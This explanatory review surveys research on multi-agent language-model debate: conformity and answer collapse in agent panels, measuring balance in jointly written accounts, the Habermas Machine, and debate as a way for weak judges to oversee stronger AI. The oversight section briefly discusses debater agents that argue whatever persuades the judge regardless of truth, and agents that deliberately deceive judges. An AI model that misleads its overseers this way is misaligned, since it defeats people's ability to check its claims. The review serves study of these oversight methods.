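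Okawa observed similar behavior in ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano that proposed investment portfolios and revised them after seeing one another's. At a low temperature, a preference for American stocks in the first round became a consensus within another round or two. In a second test, six copies of either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 compared answers written by the two models and converged on favoring their own model's answers. Higher temperatures reduced both biases.

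Lowering the temperature also strengthens each agent's own lean, though, which makes it an awkward test of conformity. In Okawa's equation, an agent that ignores its peers and chooses John 55% of the time would choose him 88% of the time if the temperature fell to a tenth of its value. The growth of the bias from round to round is better evidence that the agents influenced one another. Conformity also differed between models. In debates about assigning tasks to men and women, Okawa estimated that DeepSeek's model conformed most, while the estimates for the GPT models were below zero, which would mean they tended to move away from the majority.

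In the equation, a lean toward the right answer has the same effect as a bias, so conformity can also spread knowledge that most of the agents share. If a model usually gets a question right but the first vote is wrong by chance, discussion can return the panel to the right answer. This may be one reason Li and colleagues found more corrections than collapses.

A shared bias is hard to spot in a debate transcript because the agents may agree before reading each other's arguments. A designer can test for one by changing a detail that should not matter, such as swapping the names Jane and John or rewriting a question about rent control in the other side's vocabulary, and checking whether the verdict changes. Assigning an agent to oppose the others is not a dependable safeguard, because some models in the constitution-drafting study could not sustain that role.

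### Wording that nobody can object to

None of these experiments could detect vague wording, because the agents had to choose an option, rank items or name amounts of money. A panel that writes an account can choose its own wording. If one advocate expects rent control to reduce supply by 1% and another expects 15%, both might accept the sentence "Rent control may affect housing supply in some circumstances" without either changing its estimate.

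The designer can expose the problem by asking each advocate separately what the sentence implies, such as how many apartments a city with 100,000 would lose. Answers of 1,000 and 15,000 would show that the advocates still disagree and that the shared wording hides it. The designer can also ask what finding would prove the sentence false. If neither advocate can name one, the reader learns almost nothing from the sentence.

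An agent pressed for precision may make up a number. When the evidence is missing, the agent can still be precise by writing that nobody has it, as the drafter did in the invented mine dispute.

### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to make some agents more stubborn. Yao and colleagues wrote eight prompts that gave agents different personalities, ranging from a "troublemaker" who values independent reasoning to a "peacemaker" who values harmony. They tried every combination in two-agent debates. The worst combinations usually had very agreeable agents, and many of the best paired a more stubborn agent with a more agreeable one.

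But the differences were small. On common-sense questions, two Qwen agents scored between 82.0% and 83.9% depending on their prompts, and 83.6% with no such prompt. One Qwen agent working alone scored 85.5%. When Qwen debated Llama, scores ranged from 79% to 82%, and the highest-scoring pair were both troublemakers. With dozens of combinations tested, a few would beat the ordinary debate by luck. Changing the judge's prompt made little difference.

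Stubbornness also prevents agents from conceding when they are wrong. Li and colleagues calculated the effect of having every panel in the 6,525 debates keep its original majority answer. This policy would have avoided all 251 collapses but lost all 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. It would make sense only if a collapse were considered at least 3.2 times as bad as a missed correction.

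Having agents answer privately before the discussion takes little effort, but it doesn't stop them from yielding later. Agents in the debates run by Yao and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Pappu and colleagues all answered privately first, and some still yielded. The private answers did make it possible to see who had changed position and to count the collapses.

In *Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026), six agents privately judged whether a user's answer to an exam question was correct, and then discussed it. Their accuracy fell in an ordinary discussion. In other discussions, each agent also saw a ranking of its peers by how readily they endorsed a user's answer against their own judgment. The best version of this ranking raised the accuracy of the final majority by 10.5 percentage points. Because preparing it requires no answer key, a designer could use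 the method on questions that nobody has settled. But the user was wrong in every test, so anything that made the agents more suspicious would have looked like an improvement. The experiment can't show how often they would have rejected a correct answer.

A designer can go further and keep the agents apart while they revise. This worked well in Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests, but in 12 comparisons by Li and colleagues, private revision was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate, partly because it left more ties, which counted as wrong. With partial credit for ties, private revision ranged from 1.6 points worse than debate to 0.4 points better. A tie is a smaller problem for a written account, which can report that the agents were split. The bigger problem is that agents kept apart can't share a study that only one of them has found.

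None of these studies tested a rule that agents must justify each change of answer. Yao and colleagues did ask debaters to explain their reasoning in every round, in up to 100 words, and many still abandoned correct answers. A stricter rule might require an agent to name the fact or error that led it to change its answer, and a second agent to check that the fact is true and that the opponent raised it. The nearest test is Chen and colleagues' collaborative debate, which required exact quotations and did slightly better than debate aimed at consensus. The checking would take more computation, and models can easily invent a plausible reason for a change that had another cause. An agent that detected a mistake but couldn't explain it would also have to keep its wrong answer.

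Mixed panels make a shared bias less likely to dominate, because the agents lean in different directions and conform to different degrees. Okawa gave panels of three agents built-in leanings of various strengths. The final balance of opinion ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 when the agents ran on the same model, and from −0.5 to 0.2 when they ran on GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek. Those questions had no right answer, so weaker agreement was always an improvement. The benefit is less certain on questions with a right answer. In Yao and colleagues' tests, replacing one of three Qwen agents with Llama raised accuracy on exam questions from 72.1% to 73.0%, but replacing one of two Qwen agents lowered it from 66.6% to 65.8%.

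Raising the temperature, or giving agents different temperatures, also reduced bias in Okawa's tests. The drawback, according to the equation, is that randomness weakens a lean toward the truth as much as a lean toward John. Okawa reports that portfolios performed better with more randomness, but the returns cover only about five weeks, too short a period to show that the investments were wiser.

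Stopping a discussion early limits the pressure to agree and also saves computation. Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang found in *CONSENSAGENT* that agents need extra rounds to reach a consensus when they reinforce one another instead of engaging critically. But stopping after one round would often be too late, because 149 of the 253 collapses that Li and colleagues traced began in the first round of discussion.

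They therefore tested a rule that restores the original answer if the majority changes in the first round. Over 1,255 debates, it prevented 74 collapses and undid 56 corrections, which raised accuracy by 1.4 points. All of the benefit came from four model setups that were especially prone to collapse. In the other setups, the rule prevented no collapses and undid seven corrections. A designer would have to find out how prone the chosen model is to collapse before using such a rule on a rent-control panel.

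## Are accounts written by opposing agents more balanced?

A panel of agents can avoid a false compromise and still produce an account that treats one side unfairly. For example, the synthesizer may shorten one advocate's case, or describe one side's studies as findings and the other side's as claims. Someone has to examine the finished text to determine whether it treats both sides fairly.

### How to measure balance

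The simplest measure is coverage, for which a researcher lists the serious positions on a question and counts how many appear in the account. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, point out that this score rises whenever a writer adds another perspective, even if the addition makes the text too long to read or loses another group's approval. A passing mention also counts as much as a full explanation.

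Researchers can instead measure how much of the text reflects each side, but then they have to decide what the right share is. *When Bigger Isn't Better* uses two standards for news summaries. Under the first, left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning sentences should each make up a third of the summary. Under the second, their shares should match the mix of source articles, so if six of ten articles lean left, two are centrist and two lean right, the shares should be 60%, 20% and 20%. A summary of those articles can't meet both standards, and neither standard depends on which articles got the facts right.

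Many tests use another language model to grade the responses. *Clash of Languages* (2026) does this with a rubric from Anthropic. The grader reads a request from each side of a topic, along with the responses, and picks one of three verdicts on whether the pair is even-handed. It also rates how fully each response complied and how much it hedged, and the researchers compare the two sides' scores. A model that refused both requests would show no gap in compliance, even though it gave the reader no information.

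Older models were poor at recognizing slanted wording. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan et al., 2026) tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral Medium could distinguish sentences that Wikipedia editors had flagged as biased from the editors' neutral rewrites. The best accuracy was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the models Wikipedia's neutrality policy made no significant difference. GPT-3.5 called too many sentences biased, and Mistral too few. Models also flagged a neutral sentence because it reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. Current models may do better, but a model used as a grader still needs to be checked against human judgments before anyone relies on its scores.

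People have weaknesses as graders too. When 147 Americans compared GPT-4's rewrites of biased sentences with Wikipedia editors' rewrites, they chose GPT-4's as more neutral about 70% of the time. But GPT-4 had also changed grammar and style, and Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect these changes influenced the ratings.

### Equal approval from both sides

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that a system can only approximate neutrality. Stray proposes a practical approximation called maximum equal approval. An equal percentage of people on each side would say the best answer fairly includes their view, and that percentage would be as high as possible.

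The later paper by Stray and colleagues turns this into a rule for choosing among several answers. The rule first eliminates any answer if another one gets more approval from one side and at least as much from the other. It then selects the remaining answer with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. The table applies the rule to five invented drafts on rent control. The percentages are the shares of each group that consider a draft fair to their view.

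| Draft | Tenants | Landlords | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: argues for rent control | 85% | 30% | 55 points |
| B: argues against it | 35% | 80% | 45 points |
| C: gives both cases and explains the trade-off | 70% | 66% | 4 points |
| D: gives both cases, but more space to the tenants' | 76% | 55% | 21 points |
| E: says only that opinions differ | 45% | 45% | 0 points |

Draft E has no gap, but the first step removes it because both groups prefer draft C. The other four drafts remain because the two groups disagree about which of any two is better. Draft C has the smallest gap of the four, so the rule selects it.

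Stray and colleagues tested the rule on 20 American policy disputes, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. They took ten questions about each from Reddit, some neutral and some angry or partisan. Five models answered as they normally would. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a "balanced" answer, with a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about the trade-offs.

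Each of the 7,434 participants read one answer on each of four issues, without knowing which model had written it, and rated how much they approved of it. The table shows the average ratings, on a scale where 0 is strong disapproval, 0.5 is neutral and 1 is strong approval.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
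| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced answer | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The rule selected the balanced answer on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other kind of answer on more than three. People rated the balanced answer only slightly lower than one that argued their own side. The drop was much larger on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26%. The researchers attribute the largest drops to people who objected to seeing the other side's case at all.

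### When one side is mistaken

These disputes all involved values. On a question of fact, a rule that favors equal approval can select a worse answer. In the reading-program example, five studies, two of which used the same data, made it 90% probable that the program raises test scores. Suppose one draft gives that figure and explains the overlap, and 85% of the program's supporters but only 40% of its skeptics consider it fair. A second draft says that "studies have reached different conclusions", and 65% of supporters and 62% of skeptics consider it fair. Each group prefers a different draft, so both drafts survive the first step, and the rule then selects the second because its approval gap is smaller. The second draft's statement is true but would leave many readers thinking the chances are about even.

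Stray and colleagues acknowledge that approval is not the same as truth. They expect readers to object to misleading arguments, which would push the rule toward accurate answers, but they leave testing this to future research. They also argue that most real controversies involve values as well as facts.

The first reply depends on readers noticing what is misleading. In the example, the people most likely to object to the accurate draft are the skeptics, who are probably wrong. Asking them about fairness instead of approval might not help, because ratings of approval, fairness and bias were strongly correlated in the survey, and earlier studies of news found that people's ratings of accuracy and fairness are also correlated. A designer could avoid the problem by checking accuracy first and comparing approval only among the drafts that pass. An editor would then reject the second draft for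 leaving out the balance of the evidence.

The rule also requires a decision about which sides to include. Stray and colleagues suggest including positions according to how many people hold them. If an account has room for four positions and the population is 1,000, any group of 250 people with sufficiently similar views would be entitled to representation. This method could include a popular mistake and exclude a well-supported view that few people hold, so an account of a factual dispute also needs a test based on evidence.

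Experiments on news coverage show that giving a mistaken view equal space can mislead readers. In 2013, Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke reported that people who read a "balanced" article about whether vaccines cause autism were less certain that vaccines don't cause it, and more likely to believe that experts were divided. In experiments Derek Koehler reported in 2016, participants learned how many experts took each side of a question, and some also read a comment from an expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at telling whether experts largely agreed on a question or were split.

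Koehler's result suggests that an AI panel's account may mislead readers even when it gives the right number. An account of the reading program could state the 90% figure and still leave readers thinking the sides were evenly matched if it then gave each advocate a paragraph of equal length.

But a complaint about false balance isn't proof of it. Participants in the survey by Stray and colleagues rarely disliked the balanced answers, but some objected to them for treating an issue as two-sided. One wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". The dispute over vouchers is partly about values, and informed people hold both positions.

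Requiring balance can also discourage people from discussing a dispute at all. *AI’s Political Architecture* cites the Fairness Doctrine, a 1949 rule that required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Many people believe it led broadcasters to avoid such issues, as a chatbot does when it refuses every political question.

### Politically mixed teams on Wikipedia

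Wikipedia has only one article on each subject in a given language, so editors who disagree about politics have to share it. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017), in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, studied more than 220,000 English-language articles on politics, social issues and science. They estimated editors' politics from how much text each had contributed to articles about American liberalism and American conservatism. They treated each article's editors as a team and measured its polarization by how widely the editors' politics varied.

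More polarized teams tended to have better articles. A one-unit increase in polarization multiplied the odds of a higher quality grade by about 19 for political articles and about 2 for articles on social issues and science. One unit is a large difference, equal to that between a team whose members all have the same politics and a team split evenly between the two extremes. The variation in politics among all editors of political articles was only 0.04, and by the same formula, an increase of that size would raise the odds by about 12%.

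Discussions on Wikipedia's talk pages suggest how disagreement might help. Polarized teams argued at greater length but less abusively, and about a narrower range of subjects. They also cited Wikipedia's rules more often, especially those that require a neutral point of view and forbid original research. Surveyed editors described worse conflicts when one person challenged a like-minded group, and these conflicts often ended in a ban.

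The study measured quality rather than balance, and its grades came from software that matches human editors' exact grade only 63% of the time. Editors also chose which articles to work on, so Shi and colleagues can't rule out that those who worked with opponents were unusually good collaborators. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), a qualitative study of the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias, reports a similar view of Serbian Wikipedia, where political differences among editors appeared to be a strength.

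A designer can borrow some of this for a panel of agents, such as by letting an advocate challenge any sentence that lacks a source. The editors' persistence is harder to reproduce. They cared enough about an article to keep returning to it, and they could undo one another's changes.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts a joint statement for people who disagree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

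Participants in small groups, usually of five, privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each participant would rank them. The system combined these rankings in a simulated election. Participants then ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, which the system used to produce revised statements. The process resembles the single-text method, except that the mediator produces many drafts.

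The researchers compared the machine with human mediators by training one participant in each of 75 groups to write statements and offering them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The result may not apply to professional mediators, who have much more experience.

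The evidence about balance is weaker. The 155 outsiders who rated the statements found the machine's clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority view. But their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, even though the article's summary says that outsiders rated the machine's statements higher for perceived fairness.

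Criticism improved the statements. Participants preferred statements revised after criticism to the originals 64% to 68% of the time. In a separate experiment, Tessler and colleagues had participants write criticisms and then rank new statements, some of which the machine had generated using the criticisms and some without them. The groups gave higher rankings to the statements that used their criticisms. This is the best evidence for letting each side object to a draft, a step that SocraSynth, MACI and DOVA lack.

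*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the project, reports that the first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave the minority extra weight. It also says that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly groups endorsed the statements. A panel of agents could hold a similar election by producing several drafts and having each advocate rank them.

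How preferences are combined affects whose views count. Suppose that four tenants and one landlord rate two statements from 0 to 10. The tenants give the first statement 9 and the landlord gives it 1, while all five give the second statement 6. The first wins on average, with 7.4 to 6, and would also win a majority vote. The second wins if the aim is to make the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible. An earlier version of the machine was tried with both kinds of rule.

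Critics have questioned whether agreement should be the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that designing a discussion to produce consensus may conflict with the participants' autonomy, and that Habermas did not recommend it. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships involved in democratic participation. *Habermolt* (2026) raises the practical problem that people still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops.

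For contested facts, the most serious limitation is that the machine supplies no information. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes the system as looking for common ground among people who are already informed. If all five members of a group believed the same false claim, a statement that repeated it could win their full approval.

The machine also starts from real people's opinions, and those people judge the result. A panel of agents usually starts from positions a designer assigned. If an agent playing a landlord accepts a draft, that doesn't show that real landlords would.

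### Opposing agents or one model?

Researchers have published very few direct comparisons between accounts by opposing agents and accounts by one model told to cover every side. The survey by Stray and colleagues did not test opposing agents, but it provides a baseline for them. One model with one prompt wrote the balanced answers, and the average gap in approval between the two sides was only 0.01. Opposing agents could hardly reduce that gap, though they could still raise approval on both sides or find better evidence, which the survey did not measure.

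Some systems write a separate case for each side and then combine them, without having agents argue. *AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) describes a system that turns Reddit discussions into news articles. GPT-4o lists reasons to agree and disagree with a claim. The system then summarizes each side, merges the two summaries and expands the result into an article. Other software then highlights biased sentences and offers neutral versions.

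Ghosh and colleagues describe the merged summaries as balanced, but did not ask people on either side whether they agreed. They used a language model to check whether the summaries were faithful and covered the different perspectives. The writing tool Grammarly gave the merged summaries an average score of 85.7, compared with 88.1 when the researchers placed the two sides' summaries one after the other. The difference was within the margin of error, and the researchers caution that the score measures only fluency.

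They also report that rewriting biased sentences reduced bias by up to 91.5%, as measured by the system's own bias detector. The detector examines one sentence at a time, so it could find no bias in any sentence of an article that left out one side's best argument.

*When Bigger Isn't Better* also used software instead of readers for its tests, but it compared several ways of making a single model's summaries fairer. A prompt with step-by-step instructions to identify different viewpoints and represent them proportionally gave the most consistent improvements. But the fairness prompts also led models from all three families to mention fewer of the people and organizations in the original articles, and no prompt did much to preserve the articles' tone toward them.

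The paper also tested whether summaries would be more balanced if the largest model in each family chose the fairest from those written by all the family's models. The chosen Llama summaries divided the space more equally, the Qwen results hardly changed, and the Gemma results got worse on most measures. A judge from the same family is not equivalent to an opponent, but these results show that adding another model does not automatically make an account more balanced.

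A useful experiment would compare, on equal terms, a panel of opposing agents with a single model that revises its own draft. People from each side would rate both accounts without knowing how they were written, and specialists would check the facts and look for missing arguments.

### How to present the remaining disagreement

Even a fair panel will often fail to agree, and the account then has to show where the agents still differ. Suppose both advocates accept that rent control holds down rents in the apartments it covers. One expects it to reduce the supply of apartments by 1%, and the other by 15%. They also disagree about whether protecting current tenants matters more than housing newcomers.

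The synthesizer can state the finding about rents once, because the advocates agree on it. Giving each advocate a separate paragraph would suggest that they disagree. Combining their forecasts about supply is riskier, because vague wording could hide how much the forecasts differ.

That disagreement belongs in a list of cruxes. An entry could include both forecasts, the assumptions behind them, and the records of construction and conversions over the next two years that would show which forecast was closer. This is more useful to a reader than two general essays for and against rent control, but it works only if the advocates can name evidence that would change their conclusions.

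Separate statements work better for the disagreement over values. Each advocate can explain in its own words why one group should come first, much as Latham, Erez and Locke ended their joint paper with three commentaries. But statements of equal length can make unequal evidence look equal. The account can reduce that risk by presenting the factual findings first, in the shared text, and limiting the statements to what the evidence can't settle.

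A dissent suits a dispute in which the evidence favors one side but the other has a specific objection. The account of the reading program could give the 90% figure as its main finding and attach a note from the skeptic that, for example, none of the studies followed pupils for more than a year. Readers would learn about a real weakness, but the account wouldn't present the skeptic's view as equally well supported. Someone would still have to check the note, because an advocate could use a dissent to repeat a claim that the panel had already refuted.

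In *KITA AI*, Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026) describe a system for policy debates that reports a failure to agree as a finding. It first creates agents to represent the people a policy would affect, each with a social background and values. The agents then make proposals and raise objections, and each objection must quote the argument it challenges. The system records these as a network of arguments and uses it to work out which proposals survive.

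For example, one agent might propose rent control for older buildings, and another might object that owners would stop repairing them. If nobody answers, the system treats the objection as conceded. If the first agent replies that owners could recover the cost of repairs, the others have to challenge that reply or concede it. The agents therefore can't create a consensus just by saying they agree. But a good proposal can fail because an agent overlooks a weak objection, much as an unanswered point in DOVA becomes a "validated concern".

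KITA AI then writes separate reports that assess the proposals under different value systems, including several philosophical traditions and the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Because the system doesn't combine these assessments into a single verdict, an official could see that a proposal does well by one standard and badly by another. The choice of agents matters a great deal because, as Mayoral-Macau and colleagues note, later steps can't recover a viewpoint that was missing at the start. They do not report testing whether people on each side find the reports balanced, and they warn against treating the agents' debate as public consultation.

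## Does watching agents disagree help a reader or judge?

Opposing agents can leave the decision to an outside judge instead of writing a joint account. The judge, a person or another model, reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. The judge may know far less about the subject than the agents, so the procedure is useful only if their disagreement helps the judge tell true claims from false ones.

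### Lies and refutations

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge picks the winner. The central idea is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, according to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose an agent claims that four independent studies support a reading program, although two of them analyzed the same data. To defend the claim, the agent has to explain away every sign of the overlap, such as identical schools and dates. Its opponent only has to quote the two matching descriptions, and the judge can then settle the point by comparing them, without reading all the research.

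This assumes that the judge can follow the refutation, and Irving and colleagues left open whether people would. It also assumes that refutations are more persuasive than lies. An agent whose goal is to win has a reason to say whatever persuades the judge, whether or not it is true.

Early results were mixed. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judge could not see, and judges did better after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found that when judges had the same information as the debaters, they did not consistently do better with a debate than on their own. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest that the results differ partly because a debater who quotes from a hidden text gives the judge new evidence, which can help even if the debate exposes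 no lies.

Elasky and colleagues then tested debate with nothing hidden. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. In three of five combinations of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors. Those judges also did much less of their own checking after the critic gave its opinion, which they treated as testimony to summarize.

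Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and the problems had answers a computer could check. But the result suggests that a reader may gain more from one specific objection than from a long exchange.

### Looking for the crux

Jiang and colleagues replace the contest with a procedure they call disagreement resolution, which draws on mediation and on double crux, a technique in which people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change both their minds. If both advocates on the rent-control panel would revise their forecasts after learning how many landlords had converted apartments to other uses, that number is a double crux.

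The procedure for agents has six steps:

1. Two agents answer a question independently and give their reasons.
2. Each reads the other's argument and identifies a crux.
3. Each reconsiders how confident it is, in light of the crux.
4. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument.
5. If their answers now match, they stop. If not, they return to step 2, for up to five turns.
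6. The judge reads the whole exchange and answers the question.

In the reading-program example, one agent might count four independent studies and the other three. The right count depends on whether two of the studies used the same data. After the first agent compares the descriptions, it can adopt the second agent's answer, and the judge can see why. If each agent adopts the other's answer in the same turn, they still disagree and have to continue.

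The procedure defines a crux more loosely than the definition of a double crux does. Any disputed premise, step or subquestion counts, whether or not settling it would change either agent's answer. Agents could therefore spend a turn on a point that doesn't matter.

Jiang and colleagues tested disagreement resolution on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and one of them was right. The pairs of models were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The researchers compared disagreement resolution with a debate in which the agents could not change sides, and with independent advice, in which the agents argued for their answers without reading each other's arguments. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

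| | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate with fixed sides | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Independent advice | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Better agent's first answer | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

After fixed-side debate, judges were right about half the time, as they would be if they tossed a coin between the agents' two answers. Disagreement resolution did better overall, but with GPT-4o and Claude it did worse than independent advice. The gap was widest on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard problems, where judges were right about 57% of the time after independent advice and 38% after disagreement resolution.

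The last row of the table shows what the judges could have achieved without any discussion. Always accepting Claude's or Kimi's first answer would have given 64.6%, slightly more than disagreement resolution. Discussion between GLM and Kimi did slightly better than the better agent alone, but discussion between GPT-4o and Claude did about eight points worse than Claude alone.

A judge often doesn't know which agent is better. Jiang and colleagues therefore ran a second test on questions selected so that each agent was initially right about half the time, which means always trusting the same one would score about 50%. Averaged over the 12 combinations of agents, judges and question sets, disagreement resolution scored about 59% and fixed-side debate about 42%. This is better evidence that the agents can find the truth by discussing a crux, since neither was more accurate at the start. But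 on Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude still led the judges to the right answer only about 35% of the time.

### Agreement traps

Jiang and colleagues use the term "agreement trap" for cases where both agents settle on the wrong answer. In every discussion in this test, one agent started with the right answer, so each trap meant that this agent had abandoned it. The judge is supposed to catch such errors, but GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted the agents' shared answer in 605 of the 607 discussions that ended in agreement.

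The judge's accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on the agents. It is approximately:

share of discussions that end in correct agreement + (share that end in disagreement × judge's chance of picking the right side)

With GPT-4o and Claude, only 2 of 367 discussions ended in disagreement, so the second term was close to zero. GPT-4o-mini was right about 59% of the time, so roughly 40% of the discussions ended in a trap. On Humanity's Last Exam, about 60% did.

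The agents' stated confidence was little help in spotting wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues counted "high" confidence as 75% and scored each statement by the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). An agent with high confidence scores (1 − 0.75)², or about 0.06, when it is right and 0.75², or about 0.56, when it is wrong. GLM averaged about 0.07 when it kept or adopted a right answer and about 0.54 when it kept or adopted a wrong one, so it must have reported high confidence nearly every time in both cases.

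A judge who sees agents disagree at least knows that something needs checking, which may be why debate did better with more capable judges. In tests with GPT-4o and Claude, disagreement resolution led debate by an average of 6.3 points with the weakest judge for each set of questions, but debate led by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger judges. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn from the conflict itself. However, the strongest judge they tried was GPT-4, which is several generations old, and they compared judges with only one pair of agents.

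The procedure also relies on agents that follow instructions and reason honestly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that neither their method nor debate protects the judge from agents that set out to deceive. In a written account, the synthesizer could reduce the danger of a trap by reporting the agents' first answers, the answer they agreed on, and the argument that led an agent to change its answer, so that a reader could look for the mistake.

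### People as judges

People reading about a contested question often already have an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, to judge whether specific claims were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. In some sessions, two GPT-4o agents with access to sources argued opposite sides for three rounds. In others, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one side, which was the wrong side about half the time. Participants could ask questions in both kinds of session.

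Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in the 448 debate sessions and went from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 sessions with a single adviser. People with mainstream views benefited most from hearing both sides. They abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of single-adviser sessions. Skeptics improved by seven points after debates and five after hearing one adviser, and their final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats.

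Debate also improved calibration. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Debate sessions scored 0.231 and single-adviser sessions scored 0.335. Someone who reported 50% confidence in every answer would score 0.25, which is slightly worse than the people who watched debates but better than those who heard one adviser.

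But the single adviser was much less reliable than a good chatbot might be. Combining the figures for different kinds of session, people were right 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If an adviser is right a share *a* of the time, and people respond to it in the same way, their accuracy will be:

0.84*a* + 0.37(1 − *a*)

When *a* is about 0.7, this equals the 70% that people achieved after debates. An adviser that is right 90% of the time would bring people to 79%, well above the debate result. By these figures, debate protects readers from an adviser that is often wrong but makes them less accurate if the adviser is usually right. On a contested question, readers rarely know which kind of adviser they have, and that is the best argument for showing them both sides.

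The University of Buenos Aires led a later study of people who knew little about the subject. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about unfamiliar science and technology. In one pair, about an aircraft accident in 2000, the true statement described the flight as a commercial supersonic flight and the false one described it as a test flight. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

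Participants chose a statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy among people who questioned a single adviser instead went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but part of it may reflect the unusually low starting point. If people had learned nothing and guessed again, their score would still have risen to about 50%. The percentages imply a group of about 90 people, and about one in eleven groups of that size would score at least 57.6% by guessing. The result agrees with the COVID-19 study but doesn't show how large the benefit is.

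Combining several people's judgments looked more promising. In a reanalysis that grouped participants and gave more weight to confident votes, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Letting people discuss a debate after reading it did not help further, which resembles the finding that voting often does as well as discussion among agents. Among people who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% were right, compared with 61% of everyone in the combined sample.

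### Can a model judge for the reader?

Carro and colleagues had models judge the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not quite statistically significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The Argentine news outlet Perfil reported the study in December 2026 and said in its headline that humans still have the advantage (*Cuando las máquinas con IA discuten entre si*). People gained more from debate than most of the models, but GPT-5.2 and Claude were still far more accurate than people afterward. The models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to learn from the debates and more correct answers that a debate could overturn.

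To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also instructed some model judges to believe something false about the topic. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in this role from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers told the judges to keep to their assigned perspective but revise it if they heard good reasons, so the results may partly reflect how each model balanced these two demands.

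Adding more judges did not reliably help either. When seven copies of Claude discussed the debates they had read, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. Panels of seven judges drawn from five models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had more varied personas, so the study can't show whether the models or the personas caused the improvement.

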